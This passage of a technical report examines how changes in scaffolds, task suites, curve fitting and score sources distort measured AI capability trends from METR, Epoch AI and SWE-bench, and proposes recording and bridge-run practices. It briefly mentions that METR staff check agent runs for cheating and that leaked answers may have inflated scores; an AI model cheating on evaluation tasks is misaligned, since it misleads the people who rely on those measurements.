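| Only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls by 40%; most others move by 5–10% |
| No task counted as longer than eight hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correction for errors in the human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with 0–60% possible |

Most of these changes lower the estimates for the newest models and barely change those for older ones, so they would flatten the trend, whereas the January revision steepened it. For Opus 4.6, a 40% drop from 12 hours to just over seven equals about three months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

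The curve shape matters because models occasionally fail at trivial tasks. The logistic curve treats such failures as nearly impossible for a strong model, so the fit becomes shallower to allow for them, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new data described a strictly better model. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

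The fall on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Even so, a handful of tasks can move the leading model's horizon by several hours.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI models was almost flat between two and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Their fit predicted held-out results better than METR's did. If they are right, raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

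GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. The leading models therefore crossed most of the flat region between those releases, and part of the fast growth since 2024 may reflect the scale. The published horizons still grow exponentially, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that.

Other errors in the human times affect the level of the trend more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. Doubling times never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every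 horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would be the exception. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have understated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the slope would be too shallow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

### The November 2026 suite

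By spring 2026, the leading models were becoming too capable for the January suite to measure well. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, used new, harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours.

The report's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. This looks like an acceleration compared with January's estimate of 131 days since 2023, but a slowdown compared with January's 89 days since 2024. It almost equals the 109 days that the oldest suite had given for models since 2024. None of these comparisons can show whether the models' pace changed, because the tasks have changed again and the fits don't necessarily cover the same period. To detect a change of pace, an analyst needs the same models and the same start date on both suites.

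News coverage has already mixed up the versions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but the original figure was seven. Four months is close to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months suggests steady progress when compared with four months, but suggests that the pace has almost doubled when compared with seven.

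The new suite also contains more open-ended work. For example, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Progress on such work may follow a different trend from progress on automatically scored coding tasks. METR had already found similar exponential trends in several domains but at very different levels, so changing the mix of tasks can move the horizon even if the trend in each domain stays the same.

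### Epoch AI's new start on SWE-bench Verified

When Epoch AI overhauled its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026, it started a new series, version 2.0.0, and hid the older runs by default.

Scores rose, but Epoch's documentation doesn't list the old and new scores side by side, so readers can't tell whether all models gained equally. If the newest models gained most, for example because they make better use of a large token budget, the new series will be steeper than the old one as well as higher. Readers could check this with pairs of old and new scores, as they can for METR. Even a few pairs would help, although METR's five pairs on the old tasks were too few to show how the harness affected the slope.

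Models that Epoch didn't rerun drop out of the default chart, which shortens the series. Epoch accepted a similar tradeoff when it corrected FrontierMath.

The version numbers are an improvement. In the month after the restart, Epoch released three smaller updates and said none of them should affect existing scores. One added Claude Code and Codex as optional scaffolds. An analyst who records the version number and scaffold with each score can later tell which scores are comparable.

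### Two forecasts for the same benchmark

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, show how much two forecasts can differ because of elicitation. They first fitted a line to the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from those ratings to benchmark scores. In tests on past data, this two-step method had an average error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates.

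The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified used 17 models, all run with the same simple scaffold, a limit of 50 messages and no extra attempts. The high-elicitation forecast added public leaderboard results from other teams' scaffolds.

| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured | about 33% | 62.2% |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Expected date of a 90% score | January 2028 | March 2026 |

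The two dates are 22 months apart, and the low-elicitation date falls outside the high-elicitation forecast's 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

The forecasts differ in both slope and level. On the logit scale, the measured gap between low and high elicitation is 1.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the forecast gap for January 2026 is 1.7. Adding Sonnet's gap to the low-elicitation forecast would have given about 80%, instead of the high-elicitation forecast of 87%. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the scaffolds in the high-elicitation data almost always differ between data points. If teams built the best scaffolds mainly for the newest models, the high-elicitation curve would be too steep.

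By early February 2026, the top reported score was 80.9%, six points below the high-elicitation forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with the minimal scaffold on SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard, 23 points above the low-elicitation forecast, which was for simple scaffolds. In September, three models scored 96% or more with a similarly plain scaffold, at least 16 months before the date forecast for 90%.

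The forecast was inaccurate even though holding the scaffold fixed was good practice for comparing the 17 models. Most of those models predated the shift to reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this might make their forecast too conservative. Leaked answers may also have raised the later scores, as OpenAI suspected. Newer models also seem to depend less on the scaffold in this test. The best scaffold had added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, while in February 2026 only four points separated the top reported score from the best one with the minimal scaffold.

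On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the same method gave two dates for a 90% score that were only six months apart, December 2026 and June 2027. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to people having put far less effort into scaffolds for Cybench. If so, even the high-elicitation forecast partly reflected low elicitation, and the gap could have widened later as people built better scaffolds.

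## Do combined capability indices remove the distortion?

Analysts can combine dozens of benchmarks into an index to avoid depending on any single one. In such an index, a change in measurement conditions that helps every model on a benchmark equally doesn't distort the trend, but one that helps later models more than earlier ones still does. Adding benchmarks reduces this distortion only if their errors run in different directions.

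### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on one equation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the inverse of the logit, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI, an older set of abstract puzzles, a slope of 0.21. A model therefore has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

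Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Models scored on both an old and a new test link the two, so Epoch can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they never took the same test. The fit doesn't use release dates. The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

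### Which errors cancel

In this invented example, two tests each have a slope of 0.1. An early model took only the old test and a late model took only the new one. A middle model, the bridge model, took both. The old test puts the early model's capability at 120 and the middle model's at 130. A better scaffold multiplies a model's odds of success on the new test by 1.5.

| Who gets the better scaffold on the new test | Middle model's score | Late model's score | Estimated difficulty of new test | Late model's estimated capability |
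|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27% | 50% | 140 | 140 |
| Both models | 36% | 60% | 136 | 140 |
| Late model only | 27% | 60% | 140 | 144 |
| Middle model only | 36% | 50% | 136 | 136 |

If both models get the scaffold, the new test looks four points easier and the late model's capability stays at 140. In general, if a change adds g logits to every score on a benchmark, the estimated difficulty falls by g/α and no capability changes. If only the late model gets the scaffold, its capability comes out four points too high. (A real fit also estimates the slopes, so some of the error can end up there.)

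Unlike a plain average of scores, a combined index can use self-reported scores on one benchmark and independent runs on another without distorting the trend, as long as conditions stay the same within each benchmark.

Adding benchmarks also reduces the effect of a single bad score. Suppose a model should score 50% on each of four tests as steep as ARC-AGI, and the tests' difficulties are already known from other models' scores. If one of its scores is inflated to 60%, a least-squares fit puts its capability about 0.5 points too high. If all four scores are inflated to 60%, the error is 1.9 points, and it would be the same with forty scores inflated this way.

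### The rules for choosing scores

Several of Epoch AI's data rules guard against the problems described in earlier sections. Epoch treats FrontierMath's two versions as separate entries, each with its own difficulty, so the higher scores on version 2 don't automatically raise a model's estimated capability. If a model has scores on both versions, Epoch uses only the version 2 score. This avoids counting one test twice, but it also discards direct comparisons between the versions, so they have to be linked through other benchmarks.

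The index has only one entry for SWE-bench Verified, although Epoch restarted that series in February 2026 and scores rose. If the fit still includes runs from before the restart, models that Epoch didn't rerun will look too weak on this test. The original paper excluded SWE-bench results from specially built scaffolds because they could make a model's capability estimate unrepresentative.

When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different reasoning levels or hosting companies, Epoch keeps the highest. This removes many low scores caused by faulty hosts, but it also favours models with more settings, and those models are mostly newer. If six reasoning levels were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be 3.8 points too high on average, or about one ECI point on a test with a slope of 0.15. The real bias is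 probably smaller, because the highest reasoning level often is the best.

Epoch combines scores only from models with the same name and release date. This matters because mixing up versions can change which models are in the frontier series. An earlier Epoch table may have credited the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with the results of the September 2024 version. It listed the May version at 132.32 points, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table that Epoch used in September 2026, the May version has 127.17 points and the September version has 132.69. After the change, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is part of the frontier series.

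Each model also needs at least four benchmark scores. In 2026 Epoch changed the statistics behind the index, partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Under the new method, at least four of a model's scores must lie between 10% and 90%, where they are most informative.

Perfect scores are still awkward because they have no finite logit. Epoch lowers any score above 99.9% to 99.9%. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, a perfect score capped at 99.9% would by itself imply a capability 33 points above the test's difficulty. Capped at 99%, it would imply 22 points. A model's other scores limit this effect, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that the choice of cap still matters. It matters most for the newest models, which have the most scores near 100%.

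### Do the sources change with time?

Epoch publishes the source it uses for each benchmark, and the original paper gives many of the benchmarks' release dates. Putting the two together shows a strong pattern:

| Source of scores | Benchmarks with a date | Median release date | Released before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | 14 | September 2019 | 13 |
| Outside leaderboards | 15 | January 2025 | 1 |
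| Epoch's own runs | 5 | August 2024 | 1 |

WeirdML and Terminal-Bench are dated here by their first versions. The self-reported group includes MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Its only recent member is Cybench.

These dates refer to the tests, but the models probably follow the same pattern. Strong recent models would get nearly everything right on the oldest tests, so their place on the index depends mostly on their scores on newer ones. The early part of the ECI trend therefore depends more on self-reported scores than the recent part does.

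This shift wouldn't distort the trend if every model took each test under the same conditions, but the original paper says external scores generally don't share a scaffold. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and says Epoch's own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the problem. Those sources cover the newer tests much better than the 14 that rely on developers' reports.

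The resulting error could make acceleration look either smaller or larger than it was. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that open models released after November 2023 were better prepared for MMLU's question format than earlier ones. If the same was true of leading models, the measured early trend is too steep, and any later acceleration was larger than it seems. If newer models on agentic leaderboards had better scaffolds than older ones, the measured recent trend is too steep, and any acceleration was smaller than it seems.

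The original paper doesn't report a sensitivity test by source, but it does report refitting the index 100 times on random selections of benchmarks. The median slope was 0.54 units a year on the paper's original scale, close to the main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no small group of benchmarks produces the trend, but it can't reveal an error that most of the benchmarks share, because each random selection would still contain it.

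A more direct test compared benchmarks that major developers had reported results on with benchmarks they hadn't. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A constant difference would also leave the trend's slope unchanged.

The test used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which excludes all of the self-reported group except Cybench. It also counted a benchmark as reported even if Epoch had run it itself, as with SWE-bench Verified. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether self-reported scores distort the trend. The code is public, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so outsiders could refit the index leaving out one source at a time. However, removing the developers' reports would weaken the links to models from 2023.

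### Does pooling average out scaffold effects?

Hardy and colleagues favour combining benchmarks. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. This would cut the noise, relative to the real differences between models, to about a quarter of its previous size.

Their formula shows where the improvement comes from. With N tasks in total, spread over n_B benchmarks and run with n_S scaffolds, the error variance in a ranking is

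σ²_MS / n_S + (σ²_MB + σ²_MBS / n_S) / n_B + (σ²_MT + σ²_e / n_S) / N

Here σ²_MB measures how much some models are better suited to particular benchmarks, and σ²_MBS measures how much that depends on the scaffold. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier reliability formula. Adding benchmarks shrinks only the middle term, so the scaffold error σ²_MS / n_S remains.

Zhang and colleagues, who criticize undisclosed scaffolds, argue that the effects don't average out because "harness contributions do not have zero mean". They are probably right, since people design scaffolds to raise scores. But they don't estimate the average effect across benchmarks, and a positive average isn't enough to distort the ECI trend. If old and new models gain equally on a benchmark, the gain lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty instead of raising the models' estimated capabilities. The trend is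 distorted only if the average gain changes with release date.

Both groups can be right, because a ranking can be stable while the slope is wrong. Suppose four successive models would score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on each of nine benchmarks, but the last two run with scaffolds that add 5 points. The scores become 40, 50, 65 and 75. The models are still in the correct order on every benchmark and in the average, but the fitted slope is 12 points per release instead of 10.

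If the gain varies between benchmarks, pooling more of them narrows the confidence interval without bringing the estimated slope any closer to the true one. For example, if the gain averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 6 across benchmarks, the average over nine benchmarks will still be near 5 points, with a standard error of 2. With a hundred benchmarks, the standard error would fall to 0.6, but the average gain would still be near 5 points.

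### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

The original paper fitted two connected lines to the index and found that progress sped up from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year around April 2024. That is 1.95 times the earlier rate, just below the paper's threshold of 2 for declaring an acceleration. In the researchers' simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. Those simulations did not include changes in measurement conditions, and such changes could cause more false detections.

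Epoch's April 2026 study, which judged its curves by how well they predicted later models' results, is stronger evidence. It found an acceleration in ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML. The favoured fit, a pair of lines, allowed both a one-time jump and a change of slope, so a single jump when reasoning models arrived wouldn't be enough to produce the faster trend. A gradual change in conditions still could.

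Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record at release;
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- the best score available on each day;
- daily values on a line between one record and the next, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

The acceleration appeared in all four checks, which is good evidence that it doesn't come from the choice or spacing of models. But all four use the same underlying scores, so they can't show whether the testers changed their methods.

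The three metrics that accelerated aren't independent either. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and the mock AIME papers, which are all in ECI, and ECI now includes METR's time horizons. Each of the three also combines older, easier questions with newer, harder ones. Of the 39 benchmarks with dates in the original paper, 17 came out by November 2023 and the other 22 from April 2024 on, which is when the fitted trend bends. If the newer tests rely more on skills at which recent models are unusually strong, the trend could steepen partly because the mix of tests changed.

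The mix of benchmarks in an index affects individual scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it 164 to 167 on an index built from software engineering tests.

#### How much depends on GPT-4

In September 2026 Epoch updated the comparison and found scores rising by 14 points a year among leading reasoning models and 6 among leading non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning line is fitted to ten models, and the oldest, GPT-4 from March 2023, came out nearly a year before the next. Refitting the line without GPT-4 raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. The reasoning line is then about a third steeper instead of more than twice as steep.

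Removing GPT-4 isn't clearly right, because that also removes the slow year that followed its release. No model in Epoch's table passed GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 121 to 130. If its score were at the bottom of that interval, the slower line would rise by 8.8 points a year.

The ten models also suggest that progress was already faster in early 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This matches the April break in the original paper and makes reasoning models a less complete explanation for the speedup.

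#### Why WeirdML might differ

WeirdML fixes the limits on attempts and tools, so better scaffolds can't raise its later scores. If changing conditions had caused the acceleration elsewhere, we would expect it to disappear on WeirdML. Epoch offers two other possible explanations for the WeirdML result. The record from before reasoning models is short, and developers may not have focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted settings.

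The shortage of early data is a serious problem. If models come out at a constant rate, halving the length of a series makes the standard error of its slope about 2.8 times as large. The first WeirdML curves that Epoch tested were also fitted to all models up to January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models, whereas the first cutoff for ECI was June 2024. The WeirdML test therefore could not show whether a trend from before reasoning models would predict what came after them.

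Epoch's point about training is plausible but harder to check. The three accelerating metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML is also an automatically scored programming test, so the explanation depends on the test's unusual limits rather than its subject. Because WeirdML is a single test, its trend doesn't combine old and new benchmarks, which could also explain why it shows no acceleration. Epoch's comparison can't separate this possibility from the effect of fixed conditions.

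#### Could changing conditions explain the whole acceleration?

The mathematics index is the best evidence that they don't. Most of its results come from Epoch AI's own runs, which use consistent settings across models, and its tests need little scaffolding. FrontierMath's larger token budget appears to have added only a few points to GPT-5's score.

The size of the change supports the same conclusion. If progress had continued at 6.4 ECI points a year, changing test conditions would have had to add about 13.5 points between September 2024 and June 2026 to produce the observed rise. That would raise a 50% score to 75% on a test where scores rise as slowly with ECI as on WeirdML, or to 94% on one where they rise as steeply as on ARC-AGI. Some scaffolds have had effects that large on single tests, but explaining the change would require an effect that large on the typical test.

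Developers' scores on SWE-bench Pro averaged 9 points higher than Scale AI's, which is a more ordinary gap. Near the middle of the score range, on a test with a slope of 0.15, 9 points are worth about 2.4 ECI points. If scores on every test were gradually inflated by that much over the same 21 months, the trend would be too steep by 1.4 ECI points a year, less than a fifth of the difference between Epoch's two slopes.

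Reasoning is harder to classify as distortion or progress. Epoch notes that longer reasoning, more computing power for each answer, and heavier reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months of each other. Someone who wants to compare models at equal token budgets would attribute part of the acceleration to larger budgets, but that part is still real progress in what the best models can do, because earlier models couldn't make nearly as good use of the extra tokens.

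The index has since risen further, with Epoch AI giving Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. September's trend line predicted about 168 for that date, and the top of its 90% interval was almost exactly 174. Epoch had changed its statistical method by then, so some of the six-point difference may come from that change.

### Does an ECI point always mean the same thing?

Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Critics object that capability indices have no natural units like metres or seconds. The size of an ECI point depends on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve.

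The data don't determine which curve is right. In the original paper, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 80% to 90% takes twice the gain in capability that a rise from 50% to 60% does, but under the straight line both take the same gain. More generally, someone could stretch or compress any part of the ECI scale, reshape the benchmarks' curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores.

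Such a change would preserve rankings but might alter the ratio of slopes. If each point above 135 counted for less than half as much as a point below it, most of the 2024 acceleration would disappear. This is a reason to be careful with claims like "twice as fast", but it is not evidence that progress was steady.

Converting to time horizons at least gives the slope a practical meaning. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a slope of 14 points a year means the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 4.3 months.

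## What should a capability time series record, and how should it be fitted?

An analyst can correct a trend for a change in measurement conditions only if someone recorded the change. The correction is much more reliable if someone also measured the same models before and after the change, but most published scores come with neither a record of changes nor these repeat measurements.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked about 102,000 published results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the maximum output length. For agentic tests, the plan and limits of the run were always missing. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both a developer and an outsider, the outsiders gave 17% of the basic settings and the developers gave none. Only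 1.8% of all pairs had scores from more than one party, so analysts can rarely see how far a developer's score differs from an independent run.

### What each row should contain

A time series can take most of its fields from existing standards for reporting individual results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a common file format for scores from papers, leaderboards and harness logs. Each record shows who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how they calculated the score. It can also link to the model's answers to individual questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping full logs and recording the exact version of the test code in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That guidance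 builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, which asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Other standards are narrower. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a template for tests of chemical and biological risks, covers how many questions the tester used, how they chose any subset, and whether the score belongs to the final model or to the best-scoring version. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a concise summary format.

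Records of agent scores need more fields. Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold's run limits, tools, memory handling, retries, logging, checks and permissions.

The table below shows a completed row for one score from Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, GPT-5.4 with their full scaffold. "Existing" marks a field that at least one of these standards covers, and "new" marks an addition for time series.

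| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.4; dated version not stated | Existing |
| Reasoning setting | OpenAI's default; level not stated | Existing |
| Access | OpenAI's own interface; 180-second timeout | Existing |
| Benchmark variant | SWE-bench Verified, 100 of the 500 problems | Existing |
| Question list | Random draw (seed 42) with roughly the full set's mix of difficulty; ordered problem IDs in the experiment's files | New as a requirement |
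| Agent scaffold | "H3 (Full)": checks each step, retries failed tool calls, can return to an earlier state | Existing |
| Tools | Only those relevant to the task, with short descriptions | Existing |
| Limits | 50 steps; 120 seconds a step; 32,000 tokens of context; 4,096 tokens of output | Existing |
| Attempts and scoring | Average of two runs, with one attempt per problem in each | Existing |
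| Hardware | Docker containers; processors and memory not stated | New |
| Run date | Not stated; after 23 April 2026 | Existing, but optional |
| Tester | Zhang and colleagues, independent of OpenAI | Existing |
| Score and error | 63.5% (runs of 64% and 63%); standard error up to 4.8 points | Existing |
| Logs | Full record of each run | Existing |
| Analysis version | Plain average; no fitted curve | New |
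| Bridge runs | Same model and problems: 55.0% with the minimal scaffold, 58.5% with the improved one | New |

The standard error is calculated from the number of problems. Few published scores come with this much detail, but what is missing still matters. If GPT-5.4 runs without reasoning by default, as GPT-5.1 did, 63.5% is the score of a much weaker configuration than the one OpenAI advertises. An analyst who entered it simply as "GPT-5.4" would then make OpenAI's progress look slower than it was.

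A benchmark's version number doesn't always identify the questions. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford harness, and compared the results with the official ones question by question. They couldn't do this for one benchmark because the order of the source data had changed, so the same selection procedure picked different questions. A list of question IDs would make such a change obvious.

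The host and run date help identify the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the weights behind an unchanged model name without notice, and that resellers may serve differently compressed copies under one name. Yet in May 2026, 98% of the rows in Batzner and colleagues' database didn't list the host. Their format requires the record's creation date but not the test date.

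Scores also change after publication, as they did in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. A dataset should therefore keep the old value and add the correction as a new row. Batzner and colleagues' database works similarly. Contributors can't edit an accepted record, and the database keeps conflicting scores. For example, it has two MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different harnesses.

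### How existing series mark a change

| Series or standard | Scaffold | Label for changes | Older scores after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Simple loop by default; Claude Code and Codex labelled separately | Three-part version number and dated changelog | Key models rerun; earlier version hidden by default |
| METR, time horizons | Chosen for each model | Numbered releases and dated update log | 14 of 33 models re-estimated; both releases published |
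| SWE-bench, Bash Only | mini-SWE-agent for every model | Scaffold's release number beside each score | Kept, with a warning about comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any, if disclosed | Harness Card for each score | Not covered |

METR's approach is the most useful of these for studying a trend, because readers can compare the old and new figures. But METR doesn't give every change a new release number. In March 2026 it corrected its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It recorded the correction in the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons* page but kept the name Time Horizon 1.1. A row labelled only "Claude Opus 4.6, version 1.1" could therefore contain either of two figures, so the row needs an analysis version.

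The Bash Only board's release number refers to all of mini-SWE-agent's code, so it can change when nothing relevant to the test has changed. The move from 1.x to 2.x was relevant, though, because the SWE-bench team changed how models give commands and stopped setting the temperature to zero. Rerunning the same model under both releases would show the combined effect of these two changes, but not how much each contributed.

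The International Network recommends three-part version numbers, in which the first part changes after a major redesign, the second after an addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. For a trend, a change's effect on scores matters more than its type. METR's correction was a bug fix that moved some horizons by a fifth, whereas Epoch AI added two scaffolds and did not expect any existing score to change.

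A better rule for a time series would be to start a new version whenever a change could affect existing scores. The tester could merge the versions later if reruns showed no meaningful difference. Finding no significant difference in only a few reruns is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent, so the tester should also publish how large a difference could have gone undetected.

### One scaffold, a grid or two series

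Zhang and colleagues consider two designs valid for comparing models. A tester can run every model with the same disclosed scaffold, or run several models with several scaffolds and report how the results vary.

A single fixed scaffold is cheaper, and it prevents improvements in tools from being mistaken for improvements in models. The usual objection is that new models may rely on features an old scaffold doesn't support. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored about 36 points lower with the standard setup than with the adapted one. But a plain scaffold can also make progress look faster. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 21 points more with the plain Terminus-2 than with OpenAI's Codex, because the older model needed more help from the scaffold. The rate of progress measured with a fixed scaffold is therefore specific to that scaffold and may differ with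 another.

Testing every model with every scaffold shows how much the measured rate of progress depends on the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept a minimum of two models and two scaffolds, with the same tasks, limits and execution environment throughout. They recommend reporting how often the models' ranking changes between scaffolds and how strongly the scaffold's effect depends on the model. For a time series, the tester should also report the slope for each scaffold.

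#### What a grid costs

Many testers can't afford a full grid. Zhang and colleagues' three-by-three experiment took 1,800 attempts and cost $216, or 12 cents an attempt, while Kapoor and colleagues paid about $1.84 an attempt for their leaderboard. At those prices, running 20 models with each of three scaffolds on 500 problems would cost between $3,600 and $55,000.

Most of that grid is unnecessary for estimating a trend. Suppose a tester runs each new model with the current scaffold, changes the scaffold twice, and reruns four models with the new scaffold each time. That makes 28 combinations instead of 60, for less than half the price. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, four reruns give an estimate of the scaffold change's average effect with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the change comes halfway through a two-year series, that error makes the slope uncertain by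 about one point a year.

Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. METR says measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check the runs for cheating and restart those that fail. Eight reruns could therefore take months, although a tester who already has a working setup for a model should need less.

Hardy and colleagues project that a better choice of benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds could cut the evaluation costs of ranking models reliably by up to 83%. The saving may be smaller for fitting a trend, which also requires accurate differences between scores.

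#### Keeping two series

For most purposes, the best design is probably two separate series, one with a fixed scaffold and budget and one with the best result obtained for each model. Epoch AI's SWE-bench data are already close to this, since Epoch labels its Claude Code and Codex results separately from those with its simple loop. METR's time horizons belong mainly in the second series, because METR picks a scaffold for each model.

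The best-result series needs limits on how much effort people put into finding the best setup for each model, or its slope will partly reflect that effort. The tester should fix and record the number of setups and the engineering time allowed for each model. The tester should also keep scores obtained around a model's release separate from later improvements. Otherwise the series might compare a 2024 model that has had two years of scaffold development with a 2026 model that has had two weeks.

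Testers should also choose the setup on different questions from those they use for the final score. The International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for scoring. On a 500-problem test, this would leave only 100 to 150 problems for scoring, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 4 to 5 points, which is too noisy for most trends. The Network describes these percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. A tester choosing between three or four scaffolds could use a small, separate tuning set, as METR does, and keep most of the questions for scoring.

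### Correcting a series with bridge models

When a scaffold has to change, the tester can rerun a few models to measure the effect. In the six-model example, the last three models had a scaffold that added 10 points, and the fitted slope was 6.57 points a quarter instead of 4. Suppose the tester reruns the third model with the new scaffold and the fourth with the old one:

| Model | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Difference |
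|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 48 | 58 | 10 |
| Fourth | 52 | 62 | 10 |

Subtracting 10 points from the last three scores gives 52, 56 and 60, and the slope returns to 4.

Real scores are less tidy. If each of the four scores in the table has a standard error of 4 points, each difference has a standard error of 5.7 and the average of the two differences has one of 4. From the bias formula, the resulting uncertainty in the slope is

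4 × 4.5 / 17.5 ≈ 1.03 points a quarter

This extra uncertainty is about a quarter of the true rate of progress, and it adds to the slope's usual sampling error. If the errors come from random variation between runs, the tester could halve it by running each of the two models four times with each scaffold.

#### When the effect differs between models

The choice of bridge models matters if a scaffold helps some models more than others. Suppose the new scaffold adds 6 points to the fourth model, 10 to the fifth and 14 to the sixth. If the tester reruns only the fourth and fifth models, the average effect is 8 points, and subtracting it from all three scores gives a slope of nearly 5 instead of the true 4. Rerunning the fourth and sixth gives effects of 6 and 14. Interpolating between them gives the correct effect of 10 for the fifth model, and subtracting each model's own effect recovers the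 true slope.

The tester should therefore choose bridge models from both ends of the period to be corrected, and check whether the effect grows with release date. But detecting this growth takes many runs. With a standard error of 4 points on each score, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 8 points, the same size as the real difference in this example. A tester who can't measure the growth should show how much the slope would change across a plausible range of growth values.

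#### When old models are no longer available

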